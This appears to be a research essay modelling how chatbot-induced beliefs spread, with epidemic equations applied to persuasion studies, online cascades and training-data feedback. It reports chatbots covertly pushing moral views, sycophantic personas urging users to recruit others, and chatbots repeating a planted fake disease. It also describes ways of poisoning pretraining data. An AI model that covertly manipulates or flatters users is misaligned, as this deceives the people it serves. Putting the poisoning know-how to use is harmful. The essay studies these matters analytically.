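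About a third of the user messages that the language model labelled delusional were not, according to most human raters. The model also read the three messages before each one it labelled. If a delusional reply from the chatbot made the model more likely to label the user's next message delusional, some of the estimated influence would come from the labelling.

All 19 people donated their logs because of harm they associated with chatbots, so the estimates describe conversations that went badly and may not apply to the many that did not. The labels record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. The model resets every running total to zero when a new conversation begins, so it cannot be used to estimate what a user still believes after a conversation ends.

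### Follow-ups of the persuasion experiments

To find out whether a change in belief lasts after a conversation, researchers have to question participants again later, as at least six experiments have done. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a chatbot argued with each participant against a conspiracy theory they believed. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed morally dubious acts, such as a manager promoting a relative, with a chatbot that covertly pushed them towards a stricter or more lenient view. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used conversations with an AI to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The other three experiments dealt with political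 opinions.

| Experiment | Subject | Time since conversation | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable* | Intellectual humility | 14 days | All |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 14 to 16 days | All |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | British politics | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | 5 weeks | Still detectable |
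| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | All |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

"All" means that the researchers detected no decline, which is stronger evidence in some experiments than in others. In the humility experiment, the margin of error is wide enough that nearly half the effect could have disappeared. In the first conspiracy experiment, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points more than a control conversation did. Belief barely changed over the next two months, give or take 2.3 points, so at most about a seventh of the effect could have disappeared.

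The conspiracy figures come from the original article, which has since needed correction. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent participant screening and stray rows in the published data. The researchers' corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, appeared in September 2026 and still shows an effect after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had also reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

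The moral judgements are the least secure of the six. Only 47 people returned, and just 26 of them had discussed acts on which the chatbot argued for a stricter view. Their average rating of how immoral those acts were rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale and was 4.7 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening, but the rise from 4.4 to 4.7 was not statistically significant. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings also tend to drift that way when people answer a second time, and the control ratings were already too close to the middle to show such a drift. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

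Effects on political opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 participants, half of them after ten months or more. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to charity about four and a half months later. Chen and colleagues still detected an effect on opinions about immigration in a follow-up of 3,412 people, and the chatbot's effect was as durable as that of a video of a human advocate.

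The change in conspiracy beliefs lasted and the change in political opinions did not, perhaps because the chatbot answered the reasons participants had written down for believing a conspiracy theory they had chosen themselves. Someone who learns that a favourite piece of evidence is wrong may never come across anything that changes their mind back. Participants in the political experiments heard several dozen claims about a policy they may never have thought about, then returned to the same newspapers and friends as before. This explanation is untested, and the experiments also differed in their models and participants.

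Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured how long people stay out of a belief after being talked out of it, which in SIR terms is the permanence of recovery. Their results provide little evidence about how long people would keep a false belief that a chatbot had given them. This is hard to measure because researchers who mislead participants normally have to correct the falsehood afterwards.

Recovering from one false belief may not protect people against the next. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged news items with and without a chatbot's help over four weeks. The chatbot corrected their mistakes during the conversations, but their accuracy on new items afterwards fell by about 8 percentage points from one session to the next. Fatigue may explain part of the fall. Even so, modellers should count these people as recovered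 only for the claims they discussed.

### Estimating a recovery rate

The ten-month follow-up gives a simple estimate of γ. If the shift fades at a constant rate, then 12.9 × e^(−10γ) = 1.9, so γ is about 0.19 per month and half the effect is gone after 3.6 months. Given the margin of error around the 1.9 points, γ could be between about 0.14 and 0.35. The follow-up did not report how many people still held the opinion, so the calculation uses the average shift instead.

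At a decay rate of 0.19 per month, 83% of the effect should remain after one month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that about half that much remained. A rate of 0.94 per month fits the one-month figure but would leave about a thousandth of a point after ten months, when Hackenburg and colleagues measured nearly two points. The two experiments used different models and issues, so their results should differ somewhat, but this mismatch is very large.

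Both figures could arise if people differ in how long they keep a new belief. If 15% of those who change their minds never change back, and the rest revert at a rate of 1.27 per month, the share who still hold the new belief after t months is 0.15 + 0.85e^(−1.27t).

| Months since conversation | Constant rate of 0.19 | Constant rate of 0.94 | 15% never revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 39% | 39% |
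| 3 | 57% | 6% | 17% |
| 10 | 15% | Almost none | 15% |

The group as a whole seems to lose the belief more and more slowly, at about 1.1 per month at first and 0.14 per month after three months, although no individual's rate has changed. This happens because the people who revert quickly have already done so, just as the most susceptible users are the first to adopt a belief. The mixture's fit to the two measurements is not evidence for it, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match any two such points. A follow-up at three months would test the mixture if it reported individual changes as well as the average.

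Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or compound it. If 39% of a shift survived each month and a monthly conversation always added the same amount, the total would level off at about 1.6 times the effect of one conversation, by the same arithmetic as for stacked messages. If some of each shift were permanent, the total would keep growing.

The choice of curve affects R because people can pass on a belief only while they hold it. Suppose each believer convinces 0.4 others a month. Over the first ten months, R is 1.8 with the constant rate of 0.19, 0.4 with the rate of 0.94, and 0.9 with the mixture. Over five years, R rises to 2.1 with the first rate, stays at 0.4 with the second, and rises to 3.9 with the mixture. Nearly all of that 3.9 comes from the 15% who never revert, assuming they keep talking about the belief for as long as they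 hold it.

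## Whether persuaded people pass the belief on

A belief can last for years without spreading if the person who holds it never mentions it. The estimates of R above assumed that each believer convinces 0.4 others a month, but that figure was invented. If the true figure is zero, the belief won't spread from person to person, even if a chatbot persuades millions of people.

### The secondary reproduction number

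The secondary reproduction number, R, is the average number of people who adopt a belief from one person who holds it. It excludes adoptions that the chatbot causes directly. If the woman with the router mentions her belief to eight people before she loses interest, and each has a one in twenty chance of adopting it, her contribution to R is 0.4.

Suppose a chatbot convinces 1,000 people. They convince 1,000 × R others, who convince 1,000 × R² more, and so on. If R stays the same and is below 1, each adoption that the chatbot causes leads to

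1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

adoptions in all, counting itself.

| R | Total adoptions per chatbot-caused adoption | Share the chatbot caused directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the belief can keep growing after the chatbot stops repeating it. Measuring R precisely matters only when it is high. An error of 0.1 either way makes little difference when R is 0.2, because the total is still between 1.1 and 1.4, but when R is 0.8, the total could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10.

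The formula also assumes that people convinced by the chatbot pass the belief on as often as people convinced by a friend. They may pass it on less often, because they may have asked the chatbot in private to avoid talking to anyone, while someone convinced by a friend knows at least one person who likes to talk about routers. If each person the chatbot convinces goes on to convince 0.1 people, and each later believer convinces 0.5, then each chatbot convert accounts for 1 + 0.1/(1 − 0.5), or 1.2, believers, including the convert. A researcher who measured only the later believers would predict 2.

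No published study appears to have measured R among people for a belief they got from a chatbot, although *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports secondary cascades among AI agents. To measure R among people, researchers would have to follow both the people the chatbot persuaded and the people they talk to, but persuasion experiments follow only the first group.

### What persuaded people would share

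The closest evidence comes from the last experiment by Costello and colleagues. Before and after talking to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory, 1,272 people wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share the post. Five language models scored whether each post supported or opposed the theory.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised belief by more than 20 points when they argued for the theory. But the share of participants who would probably post in its favour rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 percentage points respectively, and either increase could have been chance. Arguments against the theory had much larger effects on posting. Across the four models, they reduced the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2.

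Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to share something that may be false because doing so could damage their reputation. Among people who heard the case for the theory, changes in belief and in sharing were only moderately correlated (0.41), so differences in belief change account for about a sixth of the variation in how much sharing changed. Among participants whose belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction, arguments against the theory also had a larger effect on sharing than arguments for it.

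If real conversations follow the same pattern, R is lower for a conspiracy theory than for its correction. But public posts may understate how often people would pass the theory on, because people tell friends things they would never post, and the participants were unsure about their theory to begin with. Nobody read the posts either, so the experiment measured only the decision to share a belief and not whether anyone who heard it would believe it.

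### Opinions and actions

Signing a petition is another partial substitute for telling a friend, since it also makes a private opinion public. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain, in which chatbots urged participants to sign real petitions on subjects like nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Participants had to enter their name and email address for the signature to count. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

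The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the chatbot mix all the others raised it by 23.7.

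These correlations are imprecise. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the number of signatures varied little between strategies. The correlations also compare versions of a chatbot, so they cannot show whether the people who changed their minds were the people who signed. In an exploratory analysis, however, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among people who had.

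If talking to friends works like signing a petition, a chatbot could raise R without persuading anyone itself, by getting existing believers to speak up. Suppose 1,000 people already suspect their routers and each convinces 0.1 others on average. If an encouraging conversation with a chatbot raises that to 0.3, there will be 200 more direct adoptions. An experiment that measured only participants' beliefs would find no effect. However, talking to friends may work differently, because signing a petition during a paid survey takes only a minute and no friend is there to disapprove.

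### A machine's strategy over five generations

People pass on what they learn from machines when it visibly works. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game in which they chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points. A player who always takes the available link worth the most points earns at most 2,000 points. A player who takes three losses of 50 points to reach the links worth 400 can earn up to 2,650.

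The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines trained on the game. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, picked one to learn from, and copied that player's moves on four networks before trying those networks alone. Players knew that some of the others might be machines, but not which ones.

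Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used it in every generation after the machines were gone. In the other six, it lasted at least one generation and then disappeared. Every player in the last generation of the mixed populations could trace a line of teachers back to a machine, through three generations of people.

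The strategy had an advantage over most beliefs because players could see who was scoring well. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated the experiment with learners who picked a teacher at random, the machines made no lasting difference. People judging the router belief have no such score, and sleep varies from night to night. Someone who moves her router after an unusually bad night will probably sleep better the next night even if the move has no effect. Listeners have even less to check when they hear an opinion about tax policy or the claim that a chatbot is conscious.

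The game also guaranteed contact that may be missing in ordinary life. Every player after the first generation had to choose a teacher, and every player had to leave a demonstration for others. Part of their pay depended on how well their pupils did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a machine's idea can persist as it passes through several people, but it is little guide to how often people would have passed it on unprompted.

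### Broadcasts and chains online

Reposts on social media are the best-documented form of passing things on. Researchers can reconstruct who reposted from whom, although they often have to infer it from who follows whom. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* defines the scale of a cascade as the percentage of all reposts that come directly from the original post. R, the average number of further reposts each reposter causes, is 1 minus the scale. For example, if 60 of a post's 100 reposts come directly from the original, the other 40 come from the 100 reposters, so R is 0.4.

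The same calculation would work for a chatbot. If 60% of believers got a belief directly from it and the rest got it from other believers, R is 0.4, as in the table above. An average over a finished cascade is not the same as R0, because it is always below 1 when the original accounts for at least one repost. Even a post whose audience doubled every hour on the first morning will have an average below 1 once it has stopped spreading.

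Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, measured the shape of whole cascades. They defined structural virality as the average number of steps between two people in a cascade, over all pairs. If one person posts something and 99 others repost it directly, most pairs are two steps apart and the value is 1.98. If the post instead passes through the 100 people in a single chain, the value is about 34. Among a billion cascades on Twitter, popular items had spread through broadcasts, long chains and every mixture of the two, but structural virality was typically low, even for the largest cascades.

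Other platforms look similar. On the Chinese site Weibo, the median value rises only from 1.97 to 2.26 as cascades grow towards 3,000 reposts, and the very largest cascades are mainly broadcasts (*A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis*, 2020). Goldstein, Watts and Goel examined seven online domains, from messaging services to games, in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012) and found that most cascades ended within one step of the first adopter.

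If few things spread far from person to person even when sharing them takes one click, a belief that people have to explain in their own words probably has a low R too. The comparison is loose because people repost things they do not believe and convince friends in conversations that leave no record.

Cascade studies can also show whether two kinds of content spread differently, but only if the comparison is fair. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral compared about 126,000 cascades of true and false news on Twitter. False news reached more people, travelled faster and formed deeper cascades with higher structural virality. This seemed to suggest that false news spreads by a different mechanism, with more chains and fewer broadcasts.

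Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same data in 2021. Larger cascades tend to be deeper simply because they have had more chances to add another generation, so Juul and Ugander compared false stories with true ones that had equally large cascades. Almost all the differences in shape disappeared. A modeller could therefore use the same equations for both kinds of news and give false news a higher transmission rate. The reanalysis doesn't change the finding that false stories had larger cascades, and differences in shape between videos, pictures, news and petitions remained after cascades were matched by size.

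*Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) also found longer paths for false news on Weibo. Its main comparison seems to be between all false and all true items, so cascade size may again explain part of the difference. Its example cascades include a true story and a false one, each with about 600 accounts, and both are almost pure broadcasts.

### Beliefs that need several endorsements

In all of these calculations, one contact can be enough to convert a person. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that many behaviours spread by complex contagion, in which a person usually adopts a behaviour only after several others have endorsed it. If a belief always needs two endorsers, a single believer cannot convert anyone, however persuasive she is, so R0 is zero.

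Complex contagion also works best in different social networks from disease. A disease spreads fastest through ties between distant groups, because one traveller can carry it across. A belief that people adopt only after two others endorse it spreads better in a close-knit group, where a person's friends also know one another and can adopt it together.

In a 2010 study, Centola tested whether a behavior spreads further in clustered networks than in random ones. He recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and gave each of them anonymous "health buddies". Some participants were in clustered networks, where buddies had buddies in common, and others were in networks with random ties. Everyone in a given trial had the same number of buddies. When a buddy registered for a health forum, the participant got an email about it. About 54% of people registered in the clustered networks and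 38% in the random ones, and people who got several emails were more likely to register than people who got one. Because Centola assigned the buddies at random, the result cannot be due to similar people choosing one another as friends.

A chatbot could help start a complex contagion by creating believers in many places at once. Suppose everyone has ten friends, and 5% of people believe the router claim because a chatbot told them so. If those believers are scattered at random, about 9% of the remaining people have at least two believing friends. If an agreeable answer from the chatbot counts as one of the two endorsements a person needs, one believing friend is enough, and about 40% have at least one.

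Whether people treat an AI's agreement as an endorsement is uncertain. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. A quarter talked to it alone. The rest, in three groups, were joined by an AI companion called Yuu, which the chatbot also tried to persuade. Yuu began sceptical, but in two of those groups it came to agree in the third of five rounds. Participants' own acceptance of the argument, which they rated afterwards, jumped in the same round.

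People who had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, when Yuu was persuaded than when Yuu stayed unconvinced. But they did not change significantly more than people who had no companion. Without that chat, people with a persuaded Yuu changed slightly less than people who were alone, though this difference could be due to chance. An unconvinced Yuu clearly reduced people's attitude change, by 0.36 points compared with having no companion. So the experiment is better evidence that an AI's doubts discourage people than that its agreement encourages them. The attitude measure was also crude, because it compared how well people said they ate, when asked before the conversation, with how well they said afterwards that they would like to eat.

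### Different causes of the same curve

Without data on who influenced whom, researchers often try to infer contagion from the shape of a curve. If a belief spreads only by contact and nobody drops it, the share of believers i follows di/dt = βi(1 − i), and the result is an S-shaped curve:

i(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(t − m)))

where m is the time at which half the population believes. With β = 0.1 per day, the share rises from 10% to 90% in 44 days.

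Shared-source spread can produce exactly the same S-curve with an R of zero, if the share of people using a chatbot follows that curve and everyone adopts the belief when they first ask the chatbot about it. *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017) describes the same difficulty with online petitions. Signatures often follow an S-curve, which researchers have tended to read as a sign of viral spread, but total signatures alone cannot distinguish viral spread from a series of broadcasts.

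Researchers have mistaken shared exposure to advertising for contagion between people. In the 1950s, sociologists studied how doctors in four Illinois towns began to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline, and the study became a textbook example of contagion among colleagues. In 2001, Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien added data on the drug companies' advertising, and the evidence for contagion disappeared because the doctors had been exposed to the same salesmen and journals.

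Data on friendships help researchers measure contagion, but friends may also act alike because they were already similar. In a 2009 study, Sinan Aral and colleagues tracked the adoption of a mobile service among 27 million users of Yahoo's messaging network. Users were more likely to adopt it if their friends had, but similarity between friends explained more than half of what looked like contagion.

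Even when a belief does spread from person to person, the curve of its spread may not be enough to identify the kind of contagion. In 2020, Laurent Hébert-Dufresne, Samuel Scarpino and Jean-Gabriel Young showed that two simple contagions that help each other spread can produce the same population-level curve as one complex contagion. A belief about routers might suddenly become more common because people need to hear it twice before they accept it, or because a separate scare about mobile phone masts is making them more receptive.

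### A model fitted to health misinformation

*Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2026) fits an extended SIR model to about 360,000 tweets from a collection of COVID-19 misinformation. The model has three groups for the disease and three for misinformation, but no term connects the two halves, so the misinformation half is an ordinary SIR model.

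The fitted transmission rate was 0.204 per day and the recovery rate 0.139, which gives an R0 of 1.47. For that R0, the standard SIR equations predict that 6% of people will be sharing misinformation at the peak and that 56% will have shared it by the end. Sikosana and colleagues report the same figures. They present the 56% as evidence that the extended model improves on SIR, which they say predicts near-universal exposure, but SIR predicts that only when R0 is high.

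In a second version, the transmission rate changed each day with the sentiment of the tweets, their length, and the number of likes and reposts they received. This added three parameters and reduced the average error by 5.5%. In the fitted model, more likes and reposts were associated with slower spread, the opposite of what one would expect. Sikosana and colleagues suggest that moderators may have stepped in, or that engagement rose only after a surge. They describe the coefficients as associations, not causes, and list several robustness checks they did not carry out.

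Both versions of the model assume that people get a claim only from others who shared it. But the tweets date from March to July 2020, when people around the world were watching the same press conferences and searching for the same symptoms. If a television interview prompted 10,000 people to tweet the same false claim independently, the model would attribute nearly all of those tweets to contagion. It might fit the data just as well, with the same R0 of 1.47, even if no sharer had influenced any other. The second version's better fit does not show that sharers influenced one another, because public mood can change for the same reasons that people start sharing.

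### The dispute over the "infodemic"

The World Health Organization popularised the word "infodemic" in February 2020 for the excess of true and false information about COVID-19. Matteo Cinelli and colleagues took the comparison with an epidemic literally in *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* (2020) and estimated an R0 for discussion of the virus on each of five platforms. Felix Simon and Chico Camargo criticised the word in *Autopsy of a metaphor* (2021), partly because people choose what to read, believe and share. Sander van der Linden and David Robert Grimes argued in 2024 that epidemiological models suggest misinformation does spread like a virus.

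The objection about choice is weaker than it looks, because epidemiologists already model choices such as staying at home or getting vaccinated by changing β or the number of susceptible people. If the friend adopts the router theory because the woman told him about it, his adoption counts towards R even if he weighed the theory carefully first.

The defence also has a weakness, since a model can fit well without proving contagion. Both sides could settle the matter for a particular belief by testing whether a person who adopts it makes their contacts more likely to adopt it.

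### How to measure it

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that came close to the right design for testing whether persuaded people pass a belief on. In groups of 10 to 28, 1,265 people rated political statements as true or false on a five-point scale, saw other people's ratings, and could then revise their own. Each person in the control groups saw the views of three other participants. In the treatment groups, a personalised chatbot that had the right answer replaced one of the three.

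People with a chatbot moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 in the control groups. They also chose to follow participants with more accurate views. But everyone in the treatment groups had a chatbot, so the people they followed may have been more accurate because they had chatbots too. If Proma and colleagues had given chatbots to only half the people in each group, they could have measured how far the people without one moved.

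A similar experiment could estimate R among real friends. Researchers would recruit pairs of friends and randomly assign each pair to one of two groups. In the first group, one friend from each pair would talk to a chatbot about a little-known claim, chosen to be true so that the study doesn't spread a falsehood. In the second, one friend would talk to it about something unrelated. Random assignment would make friends equally similar in both groups, and a television programme about the claim would affect both groups equally.

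Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in each half, and the conversation produces 200 extra believers among the people who had it. A month later, 10 more friends believe the claim in that half than in the other. That is 0.05 adoptions per extra believer, counting one friend each, so if people have about eight friends of this kind, R is about 0.4.

Measuring this effect would need a large sample. If 5% of the friends would have believed the claim anyway, a difference of 10 in 1,000 could easily be due to chance. Distinguishing that difference from zero would take about 4,000 pairs in each half, and a usable estimate would take closer to 10,000.

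## Chatbots as a shared source, and the loop through training data

When many people in a village fall ill in the same week, an investigator wants to know whether they drank from the same well or caught the disease from one another. If a well became contaminated on Monday, the people who drank from it fall ill within a few days of each other, whether or not they have met. An infection that spreads from person to person starts with one or two people, and each new group of cases appears some days after the last. Closing the well ends an outbreak caused by its water but does little about one that is spreading between people.

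Like a well that stays contaminated, a chatbot can keep spreading a belief because people keep coming back to it. Some of those people also pass the belief on to their friends, so a useful model has to include both spread from the chatbot and spread between people.

### Adding a source to the epidemic equations

Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010), in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*, made this possible by adding one term to a standard epidemic model. If I is the share of people who hold a belief, then

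dI/dt = (a + βI)(1 − I) − γI

where a is the rate at which people adopt the belief without contact with anyone who holds it. The transmission rate β and recovery rate γ have their usual meanings, except that people who drop the belief become susceptible again. That suits the router theory, since a woman who stops blaming her router may ask the chatbot about her sleep again next winter. Hill and colleagues meant a to cover any cause other than social contact. *Understanding Social Contagion in Adoption Processes Using Dynamic Social Networks* gives a company's advertising as an example, and a chatbot's answers belong in the same place.

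Suppose a is 0.001 per day, γ is 0.01 per day, and believers never convince anyone, so β is 0. The share of believers levels off when adoptions balance losses, at a/(a + γ), or about 9%. If β is 0.005 instead, setting the rate of change to zero gives 5I² + 6I − 1 = 0, and the share levels off at about 15%. R0 is only 0.5, so the belief would die out without the chatbot. With the chatbot, believers account for more than 40% of new adoptions once the share levels off.

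| R0 | Long-run share without the source | Long-run share with the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 15% |
| 1 | 0% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 54% |

The source matters most when R0 is 1 or less. When R0 is 2, the belief would be common anyway, and the chatbot mainly helps it start sooner. Hill and colleagues point out that any value of a above zero keeps some people believing, so there is no longer a threshold and R0 has no obvious definition in their model. The ratio β/γ still gives the number of people a lone believer would convince, but it no longer determines whether the belief survives.

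An a of 0.001 per day is high, since it means about 3% of non-believers adopt the belief every month. In the earlier invented example, one user in 5,000 came to blame the router each month, which is about 1/150 of that rate. At this lower rate and the same γ, about 0.07% of users would hold the belief if nobody passed it on, and 0.13% would if R0 were 0.5. A low R0 can therefore double the number of believers when a belief is rare. It adds proportionately less to a common belief, because more of each believer's friends already hold it.

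Hill and colleagues applied the model to obesity in the Framingham Heart Study, which has examined people in a Massachusetts town since 1948. People became obese at a rate of about 2% a year, plus half a percentage point for each obese friend, relative, neighbour or co-worker, and stopped being obese at about 4% a year. Without the effect of contacts, these rates would leave about a third of people obese in the long run. With it, Hill and colleagues predict about 42%. They used only existing ties, so the effect cannot be due to people choosing similar friends, but it could be due to a shared cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant.

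In the model, believers cluster among friends only if β is above zero. If a survey found that friends of people who blame their routers were no more likely than anyone else to hold the belief, that would be good evidence that it was not passing between friends. Finding a cluster would be weaker evidence that the belief was passing between friends, because friends who both sleep badly may each have asked the chatbot.

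### The surge of April 2025

Lopez found almost no Spiral Personas from before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been available since May 2024. A few appeared over the next three months, and then the number rose sharply at the start of April. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* considers three ChatGPT updates as possible causes. Many people blamed the notably sycophantic version that Lopez dates to April 28. Some users credited the April 10 update, which let ChatGPT remember past conversations. Lopez thinks the March 27 update is the most likely cause because it came just before the surge.

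An update on April 10 or 28 cannot have started a surge that was already under way, unless OpenAI had tested the update on many users beforehand. Lopez considers this possibility for the memory feature but doubts that the testing was extensive enough.

That leaves the March 27 update as a possible cause, but the dates alone cannot confirm it. A rush of new users in the same week, or one widely read post containing a seed, would have produced the same sequence of events. If the update was responsible, it might have made the chatbot adopt the persona more often without prompting, which would raise a, or made the persona urge users more strongly to recruit others, which would raise β.

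The shape of the rise could help distinguish a jump in a from a rise in β. A jump in a might take weekly cases from 5 to 50 and keep them there, whereas a rise in β is more likely to take them from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. New cases would have to double about every two days for person-to-person spread alone to multiply them by ten within a week. In Lopez's typical case, a user takes weeks to get from the awakening to introducing the persona online, so such an abrupt surge would suggest that the chatbot itself was the source.

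But posts lag behind awakenings. If people wait between one and six weeks to post, a one-day jump in awakenings produces a steady five-week climb in posts, which looks a lot like contagion.

Lopez also found no direct reports of another company's chatbot "waking up" for somebody who had not used ChatGPT first, yet suspects that almost any model will produce a Spiral Persona for a user who tries to get one. If seeds passed between users had caused the surge, some newcomers would presumably have pasted them into a different chatbot. This is only modest evidence for a shared source, because ChatGPT was also the chatbot that most people used.

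OpenAI could learn much more from its records if it had given the update to a random group of users a week before everyone else. An immediate rise in cases in that group alone would show that the update had caused it. A rise among the other users before they received the update would suggest that people in the first group were passing the persona on.

### Public and private pathways

So far a has been a constant, but the effect of a chatbot's answers may depend on what people hear elsewhere. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, describe two pathways by which AI may loosen people's ordinary criteria for what counts as a mind, or as a trustworthy source. On the private pathway, conversations with a chatbot gradually change how a person forms beliefs, for instance by leading them to give more weight to what it says. On the public pathway,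 news, marketing, entertainment and online arguments about AI unsettle even people who never use it.

Pollak and colleagues suggest that each pathway strengthens the other. Someone who has heard serious people debate whether AI is conscious may find it easier to believe their own chatbot has a mind. If they then write about it online, they add to the debate.

In the model, this would make a rise with the number of believers. Suppose that a = a₀ + cI, where c measures how much public talk adds to the chatbot's effect. The equation becomes

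dI/dt = [a₀ + (β + c)I](1 − I) − γI

and β and c appear only as a sum. Setting β to 0 and c to 0.005 gives the same 15% as before, although nobody now adopts the belief without asking the chatbot. The number of believers alone therefore cannot show whether they are persuading their friends or making their friends readier to believe a chatbot. But the difference would matter if the developer corrected the chatbot's answers, because adoptions would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

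Pollak and colleagues offer the pathways as hypotheses, mainly about how people judge claims in general rather than about any particular belief. They also suggest that younger people may be more willing to think that AI is sentient, while older people who come to that view may find it more disturbing because they started with a firmer distinction between persons and machines. An experiment could test the link between the pathways by randomly assigning half the participants to read a news article about AI consciousness before they talk to a chatbot.

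### How posted text reaches a chatbot

Public talk about AI can also change the chatbots. Pollak and colleagues note that online discussion is plentiful and often extreme, and that some of it becomes training data for later models. Many users with Spiral Personas are counting on this. According to Lopez, an explicit purpose of many of the manifestos is to get Spiralism, the personas' quasi-religious ideology, into the training data for the next generation of models.

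A web page can influence a chatbot's answers through training or through web search, and training is slower. Before a page can affect a model's weights, someone has to collect it, keep it after filtering out unwanted text, and train a new model on it, which usually takes months. A chatbot that searches the web can find the page and add it to the prompt as soon as a search engine lists it.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to track how a false claim spreads to chatbots. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly causes sore, discoloured eyelids after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian Magazine, her team began in early 2024 with two blog posts and two preprints (research papers that other scientists have not yet reviewed). The papers contained plenty of warnings that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made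 up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", that his university does not exist, and that the methods section states that the whole paper is made up.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that presented the fabricated disease, bixonimania, as real. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. A user with sore eyes would therefore have had to persist to hear about it, which keeps *a* low.

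Other researchers then cited one of the fake papers in a peer-reviewed journal and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the chatbots treat the disease as better established. If so, the claim went from a web page to a journal and back to the chatbots, now with a more respectable source. She also says the chatbots picked up the blog posts immediately, which suggests they found the posts by searching the web. The experiment did not measure how many patients believed they had the disease.

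*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the collection and filtering of web pages to estimate how much of what people post in comments could reach training data. In the simulation, about 0.13% of collected pages could carry a posted comment into the data, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection. In the same study, small models trained on text that favoured one company over a rival came to favour that company too. Much of the effect disappeared after further training on good answers, especially in the larger of these models. A manifesto that reaches the training data may therefore have little influence on the chatbot that people eventually use.

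### The dispute over propaganda sites

Organised campaigns can post far more than a few enthusiasts can. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, reports that a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers. Critics call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard counted 150 sites in the network and tested ten leading chatbots, which repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

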